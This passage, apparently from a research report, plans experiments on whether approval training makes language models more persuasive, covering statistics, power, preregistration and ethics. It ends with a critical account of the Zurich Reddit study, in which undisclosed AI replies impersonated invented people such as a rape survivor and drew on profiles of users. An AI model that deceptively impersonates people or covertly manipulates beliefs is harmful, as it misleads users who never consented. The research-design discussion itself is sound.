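The two characteristics that mattered were a person's attitude before the conversation and their knowledge of the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI systems' advantage over humans at 8.7 pp for people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement with the stance, and at 3.7 pp for people at the 75th. The advantage was 7.0 pp at the lower level of issue knowledge and 5.4 pp at the higher level, so knowledge reduced it only slightly.

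Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to identify the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt. They estimated its effect at 15.9 pp overall and 26.5 pp among people who initially disagreed (26.1 pp in a later version of the paper). The average combination had estimated effects of 9.4 pp overall and 15.2 pp in that group, so deliberately making the system more persuasive added 6.5 pp and 11.3 pp respectively.

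Opponents may also be easier to move on some issues than on others. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment by another team in which a chatbot argued for a ballot measure and support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. The effects were larger than in that team's work on the presidential race, where opinion was more divided along party lines. A transfer experiment should include some strongly partisan issues, because otherwise its opponents may not be very resistant.

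#### Room to move

Opponents may have moved further in these results because their ratings had more room to rise, without being any more open to argument. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80. Suppose a persuader always closes 19% of the distance between a person's rating and 100. With invented starting points of 50 and 20, the first person would move 9.5 points and the second 15.2, which is almost exactly the pattern for the average combination in 2025.

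The same explanation could account for the 2026 result. If the 25th and 75th percentiles were ratings of 30 and 70, the room to move would be 70 and 30 points, a ratio of 2.3, which is close to the 2.4 ratio of 8.7 to 3.7. Hackenburg and colleagues say that less room for change among supporters may be part of the reason.

Supporters of a policy have less room to move up the scale than opponents, so ordinary persuasion should produce a larger gain among opponents. Equal gains in both groups would already hint at some agreement. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding questions about stronger versions of the policy, so that supporters have room to move. They can also report each effect as a share of the distance left to the top of the scale. Limited room can shrink a gain, but it can't explain why an approval-trained model would do worse with opponents than the comparison model does.

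### Regression to the mean

The drift of extreme ratings toward the middle is a particular problem when researchers select people for being opposed. Part of any rating is chance, such as a careless click or a story in that day's news, and people selected for low ratings are disproportionately those whom chance pushed down. Suppose that the average rating is 50, that the spread of ratings stays the same, and that ratings on two occasions have a correlation of 0.8. If researchers select a group of opponents whose average is 20, their expected average next time is

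$$50 + 0.8 \times (20 - 50) = 26$$

The opponents appear to have moved 6 points toward the stance, although nobody has tried to persuade them. Supporters selected at an average of 80 would fall to 74. If a chatbot really moved both groups 5 points toward the stance, opponents would seem to move by 11 and supporters by −1.

These drifts cancel out in the control group's overall average. As in a test of tendency, researchers should therefore subtract the control group's change separately within each stratum, meaning among people with similar first ratings:

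| Opponents with an average first rating of 20 | Second rating | Change | Change minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| Comparison model | 35 | 15 | 9 |
| Approval-trained model | 36 | 16 | 10 |

The drift is the same in all three rows, so subtracting the first row removes it. The transfer effect of 1 pp does not include the drift, provided that researchers chose the stratum from ratings given before random assignment. Researchers can also select people on one rating and take a second just before the conversation. The second rating would average about 26, and if the first was low only because of short-lived chance variation, little further drift should follow.

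Counting converts requires the same care. With a standard deviation of 25 points and normally distributed ratings, about 39% of people who first gave a rating of 45 would give one above 50 the next time without any persuasion. For people who began at 20, the share would be about 5%. So some of the 48% of opponents who came to support the stance after talking with an AI would have done so anyway. The difference between AI and human persuaders is more trustworthy, because the same drift affects both.

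### Creating resistance

Researchers can make a random half of participants more resistant instead of looking for resistant people. One way is to show them the chatbot's instructions, since an AI label alone is not enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot even without the label. When the researchers also showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

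Participants who saw the warning instructions silently argued back more, and they wrote slightly more messages, so they had not simply given up on the conversation. The researchers found no evidence that the warning's effect depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand. This suggests that the resistance a warning creates is different from opposing the policy beforehand, and that an experiment can combine the two.

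A less specific warning also works. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may select information to favour one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. General trust in AI hardly fell, so the warnings seem to have made people wary mainly of the conversation itself.

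Orchinik and Rand's chatbot always argued against the participant's initial position unless that position was near the middle, so regression to the mean could look like persuasion. They therefore caution that the change from before to after is not a clean measure of persuasion, but that the comparison between warned and unwarned people is. Regression to the mean still affects the percentage by which a warning appears to reduce persuasion, however. If attitudes moved 8 points without a warning and 3 of those were regression to the mean, a warning that halved the movement to 4 points would have removed 4 of the 5 points of persuasion, or 80% rather than 50%.

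Warnings do not always help much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some products. Random choice would have given about 20%. Perhaps people find it easier to defend an existing political opinion than to resist a product recommendation when they have no preference.

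#### A lesson in how chatbots work

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a longer treatment in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. In their interactive tutorial, LLMimic, people play the part of a language model going through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and approval training. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended a hotel.

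The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be, though the interval is consistent with anything from 26% to 49%. Participants knew that no money would be exchanged.

The tutorial raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but neither those scores nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded. Questionnaires may therefore be a poor way to find resistant people, although a sample of this size could easily miss a modest relationship. Fan and colleagues also saw less persuasion in all three scenarios, including the charitable one, and concluded that the tutorial had made people generally resistant more than it had taught them to recognise manipulation.

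Their results also show why simulated people are a poor substitute for resistant ones. The request for money came from a test by OpenAI, which reported that GPT-4o had success rates of up to 57% against another AI. Only 32% of the people in the control group gave in.

#### Using warnings in a transfer experiment

Researchers could give a warning to half the participants in every training arm. If warnings halve all persuasion, effects of 7 and 9 pp would become 3.5 and 4.5 pp, and the transfer effect would fall from 2 pp to 1 pp. Researchers would learn nothing specific to approval training from that drop. If the transfer effect fell to zero while the comparison model kept half its influence, the gain probably depended on people's trust in a chatbot that seemed friendly or confident.

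The general warning is better because it is true in every condition. A notice that the chatbot has instructions to persuade would be false in a test of tendency, where the chatbot has no such instructions. LLMimic is riskier because it teaches people that developers reward models for answers that raters prefer, which might reveal the hypothesis and make participants suspicious of the approval-trained model in particular.

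### People who would rather not talk

Some of the people who are hardest to persuade never start the conversation. Participants in the 2026 experiments had chosen to take part, many of them several times, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt in may respond differently. People who stay away don't necessarily oppose the position being argued. *Paying Not to Know* (Levy, Shayo and Yanay, 2025) reports that the Israeli Jews and Jordanian Arabs surveyed were much less willing to read about civilian victims on the other side than on their own. Social identity and group norms explained this avoidance better than practical reasons did.

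Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed adding a group that chooses for itself to an ordinary randomised experiment. In a chatbot study, researchers would randomly assign some people to a policy conversation, some to a neutral one, and let the rest choose between the two. If a share q of the last group chooses the policy conversation, the effects are

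$$E_{\text{willing}} = \frac{Y_{\text{choice}} - Y_{\text{neutral}}}{q}, \qquad E_{\text{unwilling}} = \frac{Y_{\text{policy}} - Y_{\text{choice}}}{1-q}$$

where each Y is the average final attitude in a group. The logic is simple. The choice group differs from the neutral group only because its willing members discussed the policy, so dividing the difference by their share gives the effect on them. Say that the averages are 50 in the neutral group, 58 in the policy group and 55 in the choice group, and that 40% choose to discuss the policy. The effect is then 5/0.4 = 12.5 pp on willing people and 3/0.6 = 5 pp on unwilling ones. The ordinary experiment would have reported only the average, 8 pp.

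Separate estimates for people who would and would not choose the treatment are less precise than the overall estimate. The software page *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments* gives an example about Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama, in which the standard error was 5.1 points for the overall effect, 13.1 for people who would choose the treatment and 7.1 for people who would not.

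The method also assumes that choosing a conversation does not change its effect, which may be wrong for some outcomes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people at the start whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Support from an AI was better only when chosen, but it shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Approval and influence may therefore depend on willingness in different ways.

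#### Asking for preferences first

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues extended the idea to more than two options. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. Participants then completed unrelated questions and tasks, meant to stop the first answer from influencing later choices. After that, a random half received an article at random, and the others chose one. The political articles argued for or against legalising marijuana.

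Among people who chose their own article, Fox readers' opinions were 16 points more conservative than MSNBC readers' on a 100-point scale, mostly because more conservative people tended to choose Fox. In the half who were assigned an article at random, reading the Fox article instead of the MSNBC one moved opinion by 4 points among people who would have preferred the cooking article and by 3.5 points among people who preferred Fox. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant among those who preferred MSNBC. So people who would normally avoid political news were at least as easy to influence as people who seek it out.

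People don't always choose what they say they would. Because the second half made real choices, de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues could measure the mismatch and calculate how much it might bias the results. They first assumed that people whose choice contradicted their stated preference could hold any opinion, which gives the widest possible range for the effect. They then limited how far those people's opinions could differ from everyone else's and checked how large the difference would have to be before the range included zero.

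A transfer experiment could ask people early on whether they would rather discuss a policy with a chatbot, read about it or do something unrelated. In the randomised half, people from all three groups would then talk with one of the trained models. If approval training mainly makes a model pleasant, it might have an advantage only with people who wanted the conversation. Researchers would still have to protect vulnerable people, whatever their preference, and let anyone leave.

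#### Asking for a price

A yes-or-no choice does not show how strongly someone wants to avoid a conversation, and it depends on how attractive the alternative is. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, instead asks people for the smallest payment they would accept to take part. The computer then picks a wage at random. People who asked for less than this wage take part and receive it, and the others do not take part. People do best by answering honestly, because their answer affects whether they take part but not the wage they would receive.

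In a test with short advertisements about gun control, an advertisement against gun control reduced support among willing and unwilling viewers alike. One in favour made the issue seem more important only to the viewers most willing to watch, a difference the average effect did not show. Srinivasan calculates that, under simplifying assumptions, the method needs about a third as much data as the choice design to compare two groups.

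This design still cannot reach the people who dislike the conversation most. Of 883 people in the test, 60 did not enter the experiment, nearly all of them presumably because a dollar was too little for a one-minute advertisement. A 15-minute argument about immigration would put off more people. Higher pay would bring some of them in, but it can't make them pay attention. None of these designs can reach people who refuse to join any survey.

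### Paying people to resist

Researchers could also try to create resistance with money, for example by paying £5 to everyone whose final rating stays within 5 points of their first. But people who had changed their minds could collect the money by repeating their first rating. Mummolo and Peterson's experiments showed that even 25 cents can alter the answers of some online workers. So if the effect were smaller among paid participants, their beliefs might still have changed as much as anyone's.

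It would be better to pay participants for the effort of resisting and not for their attitude ratings. They could earn a bonus for spotting false claims or for writing a good reply to the chatbot's best argument. This should make them think harder whichever side they end up on. A follow-up survey with no bonus would test whether payment had changed only what people reported. If it had, the paid and unpaid groups should give similar ratings in that survey.

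Another approach is to attach real consequences to people's own preferences, without rewarding them for appearing unmoved. In a housing policy experiment, Orchinik and Rand asked participants to direct a $100 donation to either a group that works against gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* offered people cash in place of the product they had selected, on the reasoning that anyone who had just gone along with the chatbot would readily take the money.

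Higher stakes may make people harder to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither AI nor human advice changed their decisions, even though Hackenburg and colleagues' AI had greatly increased donations from a £1 bonus. But with about 150 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was at least about a third of a standard deviation.

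## How many models and participants are needed

The random seed for a training run determines the order of the prompts and which answers the model samples, so two runs of the same arm produce slightly different models, and one may argue better by chance. A claim about approval training has to hold for other models trained the same way, not just the one in the experiment. With one model per arm, even thousands of participants cannot show whether a difference came from the reward or from chance variation between the two runs.

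Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomise clusters of people, such as whole clinics or schools. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, criticise an exercise trial that gave each of four college campuses a different programme. Body fat changed by an average of 1.0 points in the control group, 1.3 with light weights, 2.4 with medium weights and 3.9 with heavy ones. The campuses may have differed in other ways that produced this apparent dose-response pattern, and with one campus per programme no analysis can separate the effect of the weights from that of the campus. A training run is also a cluster, because everyone who talks to the resulting model is exposed to its peculiarities.

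### A worked example

Let τ be the run standard deviation, which is how much the persuasive effect varies between runs of the same arm. Let σ be the participant standard deviation, which is how much final ratings vary among people who gave the same first rating and talked to the same model. With K runs and N people in each arm, the variance of the estimated transfer effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{T}) = 2\left(\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

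Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the true transfer effect is 2 pp, σ is 20 points, τ is 1 pp, and researchers want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The standard error can then be at most 2/2.8, or 0.71 pp, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. This limits the variance to 0.51.

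If training runs did not vary, 1,568 people per arm would be enough. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, using one run per arm adds 2 to the variance of the difference between arms. That is about four times the limit, so no number of participants would be enough. With five runs per arm, the study needs about 7,260 people per arm, and with ten it needs about 2,580.

Those figures are optimistic because they treat the run standard deviation as known. Researchers have to estimate it from a few runs, so they should use the t distribution with 2K − 2 degrees of freedom, which requires stronger evidence when K is small.

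| Runs per arm | People per arm, simple formula | People per arm, allowing for few runs | Smallest detectable effect with unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible | None |
| 5 | 7,260 | Impossible | Just over 2 pp |
| 6 | 4,520 | About 10,000 | 1.8 pp |
| 10 | 2,580 | About 3,130 | 1.3 pp |
| 20 | 1,950 | About 2,080 | 0.9 pp |

With five runs and 7,260 people per arm, the real power is about 69%, and adding more people cannot raise it above 79%. Detecting an effect of 1 percentage point, the threshold suggested for ability, would need about four times as many runs and people as detecting an effect of 2 percentage points. It would need at least 17 runs per arm however many people took part.

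Ignoring variation between runs also produces false discoveries. Suppose approval training has no effect and each arm has one run. An analysis that treats every conversation as independent would still find a significant difference 38% of the time with 1,568 people per arm, and 78% of the time with 20,000, because a larger sample makes the accidental difference between two models easier to detect.

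*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick way to check whether a design has enough clusters. The number of clusters per arm must exceed the number of people each arm would need without clustering, multiplied by the intraclass correlation (the share of the total variance that lies between clusters). In the paper's example, a trial with 20 teams of midwives per arm aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which would have required 385 mothers per arm without clustering. At a correlation of 0.07, the product is 27, so 20 teams would have been too few no matter how many mothers took part. In the chatbot example, the correlation is only 1/401, or 0.0025, but the product is 3.9, so three runs per arm would be too few.

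### What the first rating saves

A participant standard deviation of 20 is plausible if ratings have a raw standard deviation of 25 and the first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.6, since 25 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 20. Even with no run variation, the example would need 2,450 people per arm without adjustment for the first rating, compared with 1,568 with it. If the correlation were 0.8, the adjustment would reduce the number to 882.

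Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, estimated that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people if each gives only a final rating, and between 200 and 600 if each also gives a rating beforehand. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested the two-rating design on 13,163 Americans and found that asking twice made effects slightly smaller. They still recommend it in most cases because the gain in precision outweighs this shrinkage. In a transfer experiment, the shrinkage would probably affect every arm, so it would make a real difference between arms look smaller without creating a false one.

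However, the first rating does not reduce variation between runs, so once researchers have a good first rating, the number of runs may become the main limit on precision.

### How much training runs differ

No published study has measured how much persuasive effect varies between training runs. Even for other outcomes, comparisons across several seeds are rare because of the cost, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. The available measurements are mostly of test accuracy, and they differ widely.

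Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe, and this overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning with small budgets, reports a similar standard deviation of about 5 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, and a 2-point gain about 99.

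Other reinforcement learning runs have been far more consistent. *PRIOR* (2026) reports a standard deviation across three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model of 0.19 points with one starting checkpoint and 1.08 with another, although the standard deviation reached 3.36 on one benchmark. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and no more than 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter ones. *SD-Search* (2026) reports 0.8 points across five runs of a 3-billion-parameter model.

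Part of the disagreement may come from occasional bad runs. In the low-scoring Greek run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. A chatbot that sometimes refuses to argue could cause a similarly large drop in persuasion. Small samples also make these estimates unreliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

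A model's behaviour can vary less between training runs than its accuracy does. Across the same three Greek runs, the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. If the number of claims in a persuasive conversation varied by a similar proportion, about 7%, a model that averaged 25 claims would typically differ from its average by just under two. At the 0.30 pp per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues found, this would change the persuasive effect by about 0.5 pp. Other behaviour is less stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small model whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

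A run standard deviation of 1 pp is therefore a reasonable planning value, but little more than a guess. If the true value were 1.5 pp, an experiment with ten runs and 3,130 people per arm would have about 61% power instead of 80%. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* shows that this loss of power is smaller with more clusters. When the true intraclass correlation was 0.01 instead of the expected 0.005, power fell from 80% to 70.8% with five clusters per arm, but only to 77.7% with 20.

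#### What has to vary between runs

Changing only the reinforcement learning seed would miss important random variation in the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models trained on the same preferences with different seeds disagree about unfamiliar answers, and that a chatbot becomes closely tuned to whichever one trained it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. Some of that variance may come from constant offsets between the models, which would not affect training.

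If every run in the approval arm shared one reward model, that model's quirks would look like an effect of approval training. Each run should therefore have its own reward model, preferably fitted to ratings from a different group of raters.

Researchers can also reduce the effect of run variation without training more models by pairing each approval run with a comparison run that uses the same prompts in the same order and the same group of raters. Subtracting one run's result from the other's then cancels out random variation that affects both equally. Steadier training can reduce the number of runs needed too. In an example from Verma, storing a model's weights in a compressed format cut the standard deviation to about a third, and the number of runs needed fell from 56 to about 7.

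### Balancing runs against people

The cheapest mix of runs and people depends on what each costs. If a run costs C_run and a participant costs C_person, the cheapest number of people per run is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{run}}}{C_{\text{person}}}}$$

If each processor costs £1.50 an hour, training an 8-billion-parameter model using eight processors for three days, as Chandna and colleagues did, costs about £860 per run. If each participant costs £4 (20 minutes at £9 an hour, plus a one-third platform fee), the formula gives 293 people per run, so ten runs with 313 people each is close to the cheapest design.

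A 32-billion-parameter run of 4,700 processor-days would cost about £169,000 at the same price. The formula then gives about 4,100 people per run, so researchers should use close to the minimum of six runs and recruit more people for each. Forty such runs would cost nearly £7 million. Shorter runs would reduce the cost. Those in *PRIOR* had only 32 updates, each using five answers to each of 512 questions.

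### Combining runs, issues and people

A multilevel model is a regression that includes several sources of chance variation at once. For a transfer experiment it could be

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \theta_{\text{arm}} + u_{\text{run}} + v_{\text{issue}} + w_{\text{issue, arm}} + e$$

Y is a person's final rating and X is their first, both scored so that higher means closer to the target stance. The transfer effect is the difference in θ between the approval arm and the comparison arm. The effect specific to a run is u, and v is how easy it is to move people on an issue. The term w allows the difference between arms to vary by issue, and e is everything else about the person and the conversation. If people discuss more than one issue, the statistical model needs another term for each person.

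The number of issues matters because researchers usually want a result that applies beyond the issues they picked. If the transfer effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 pp, ten issues would add 2²/10 = 0.4 to the variance, most of the 0.51 allowed in the example. With 700 issues, about as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used, they would add less than 0.01. Every run should cover the same mix of issues, so that no model looks persuasive just because it was tested on easier ones.

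Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's results on ten issues into one score. The average attitude change ranged from 0.017 on whether social networks make people stupid to 0.225 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, and the differences between their models also varied by issue. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that a multilevel statistical model might have been more appropriate.

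With few runs, a multilevel model fitted with standard software can understate uncertainty. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, warn that the usual tests for these models may give the wrong rate of false positives. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, raise the same concern about trials with small or medium numbers of clusters. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend a small-sample correction whenever a trial has fewer than about 40 clusters, and a design with ten runs in each of two arms has only 20.

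Researchers can average the results for each run and compare the two arms' averages with an ordinary t-test. They can also shuffle the arm labels among the runs and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The shuffle test needs at least four runs per arm to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Eight runs can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three runs per arm, it is 2/20, or 0.10.

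*The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposed a related method for comparing training procedures instead of single models. The method repeatedly resamples both training seeds and test items, and measures how much the result changes. A transfer experiment could resample training runs, issues and participants in the same way.

### Concluding that transfer is negligible

A non-significant difference does not show that transfer is absent. To show that any transfer is too small to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. For a threshold of 1 percentage point (pp), one test must reject effects of +1 pp or more, and the other must reject effects of −1 pp or less. Both do so at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −1 and +1 pp.

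Suppose an experiment with ten runs and 3,130 people per arm gives an estimate of 0.2 pp with a standard error of 0.68 pp. The 90% interval runs from −0.97 to 1.37 pp, so the result is inconclusive. With 20 runs and 18,600 people per arm, the same estimate would have a standard error of 0.38 pp and an interval of −0.44 to 0.84 pp. Researchers could then conclude that any transfer is negligible by the standard they had chosen.

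The smaller experiment was designed to detect an effect of 2 pp and could not have ruled out one of 1 pp. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, its interval would extend 1.17 pp in each direction. Researchers would need about 30 runs and 17,000 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing negligible transfer when the true effect is zero. If the run standard deviation were only 0.5 pp, ten runs and 14,000 people would be enough.

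The imprecise null result of Dalmiere and colleagues shows how large a sample an equivalence test can need. Preference optimization added 0.0066 to attitude change, with a 90% interval of about −0.04 to 0.05. If they had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than half the gain from supervised training as negligible, the threshold would have been 0.038, which is below the interval's upper end. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence, they would have needed about 760 readers per group, more than four times as many as they had, even without allowing for variation between runs.

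They calculated that they needed 731 people in total to detect any difference among the five groups, and they recruited enough. Despite their own warning about equivalence, they write in the abstract that preference optimization "provided no additional benefit", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

### A staged plan

Spending the money in stages makes sense because a failure in an early stage would make the later ones pointless. The costs below are based on the prices assumed above and an 8-billion-parameter model. They leave out staff, the ratings used to train the reward models, and running the chatbots.

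| Stage | Training runs | People | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 3 in each of the four trained arms | 3,600 | £25,000 |
| Main test | 10 in each of the four trained arms | 18,780 | £110,000 |
| Follow-up | 20 new ones in each of two arms | 37,200, of whom 26,000 return | £215,000 |

The pilot should show whether training raises approval, whether training directly on belief change produces a visible gain, and how much ratings vary between people. It cannot measure run variation well. With 300 people per model, chance differences between participants give each model's average a standard error of 1.15 pp, which is larger than the run standard deviation being measured. Even if all four arms varied equally, the pilot would typically narrow the run standard deviation only to between zero and about 2.7 pp. It would still reveal very large variation, and any arm whose results vary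 unusually widely between runs. The placebo arm might be one, because random rewards gave very different results from run to run in the experiments of Mao and colleagues.

The main test has 3,130 people in each of six groups. Four groups talk to the trained models, one talks to the starting checkpoint, and the control group discusses a neutral topic. The starting checkpoint needs no repeated runs because it is a single fixed model.

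The follow-up needs the most participants because the effect will have shrunk. If 40% of it remains after a month, the effect to detect is 0.8 pp instead of 2 pp. That requires 9,800 returning people per arm even without run variation, or 14,000 recruits if 70% return. If run variation shrinks in the same proportion, a design with 20 runs per arm needs about 13,000 returning people per arm, or 18,600 recruits. Spreading people over several delays would multiply these numbers, so the main follow-up should use a single delay of one month and only the approval and considered-judgment arms. Together, the two arms need 37,200 recruits, about half the number in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

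Using new training runs and new participants would make this stage an independent repeat of the main test. Reusing the old models would save about £35,000, but any chance variation that had made them look persuasive would affect the repeat too. If the main test finds no clear effect, the same budget could fund an equivalence test. If there is truly no effect and training runs vary as much as assumed, the immediate ratings from that test would have about a two-thirds chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 1 percentage point.

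### What to preregister

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. It is especially important here because researchers make many choices in both the training and the survey, and each choice could favour one result.

| Item | Example of a commitment |
|---|---|
| Main contrast | Approval minus considered judgment, in movement toward a randomly assigned stance just after the conversation |
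| Models | The final version of every run, whatever its persuasive effect |
| Failed runs | Replace only those that meet a written definition of failure, and report how many each arm had |
| Excluded people | Only for reasons recorded before random assignment, such as failing a writing test |
| Missing final ratings | Assume no change in the main analysis, then check the result with bounds |
| Analysis | A multilevel model with a small-sample correction; the t-test on run averages decides if the two disagree |
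| Negligible transfer | A 90% interval entirely between −1 and +1 pp |
| Stopping rule | Two batches of runs, with no test of the main contrast until both are complete |

The stopping rule prevents researchers from continuing to collect data until they get the result they want. If they test for a difference five times as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. They can still adapt the sample size safely. After the first batch, a statistician outside the team could estimate how much runs vary within each arm, without revealing how the arms compare, and use that estimate to decide how many runs the second batch needs. The plan should state the maximum number of runs.

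Researchers should also label any analysis they add later as exploratory. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered an estimate of how persuasion rises with computing power across all models. They later added separate estimates for models they had fine-tuned themselves and models that companies had trained, and labeled these as exploratory.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos have shown that researchers can preregister reinforcement learning experiments too. They published their criteria before training and included a control with random rewards. Training made their model 9.1 percentage points better at following an instruction to think in English, which they reported as a real improvement that fell short of their target.

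## Ethical limits on persuasion experiments

The most informative experiment on transfer would change real people's opinions on issues they care about and leave the changes in place for at least a month. It would include people who resist persuasion, and the researchers would tell participants little about its purpose. Each of these features also raises the risk that participants will end up with false beliefs or feel used by the researchers.

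### An experiment without consent

The best-known case of researchers putting realism ahead of consent took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write replies to 1,061 posts and published them, without the users' or moderators' knowledge, from accounts that appeared to belong to people.

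*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' anonymous draft, describes software that randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the software generated 16 candidates, had a language model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and waited at least 10 minutes before posting it.

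| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, fine-tuned on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The draft reports that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and that no user suggested an AI might have written them.

Some accounts used invented identities. In *META*, a post to the forum's users, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they falsely told the model, in their prompt for profiling users, that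 the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the study would not have been feasible with disclosure and that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication, apologise publicly and require moderators' permission for such studies. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

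The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordinating with online communities before experiments. But it called the risks "minimal" and said suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings.

The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people. The researchers replied on Reddit that none of their comments had argued for harmful positions, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer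 announced formal legal demands.

The researchers then decided not to publish. The university also qualified the draft's statement that its ethics committee had approved the study. According to a spokesperson quoted by 404 Media, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

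The university had a point about the risk to most individuals, since people go to this forum to have their opinions challenged. But these users had not agreed to let researchers profile them or to take advice from an invented rape survivor. The researchers also could not know which readers had lived through something similar. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI comments made public after the experiment ended, adds that rules based on individual consent can miss harm to a community. It suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and prohibiting impersonation.

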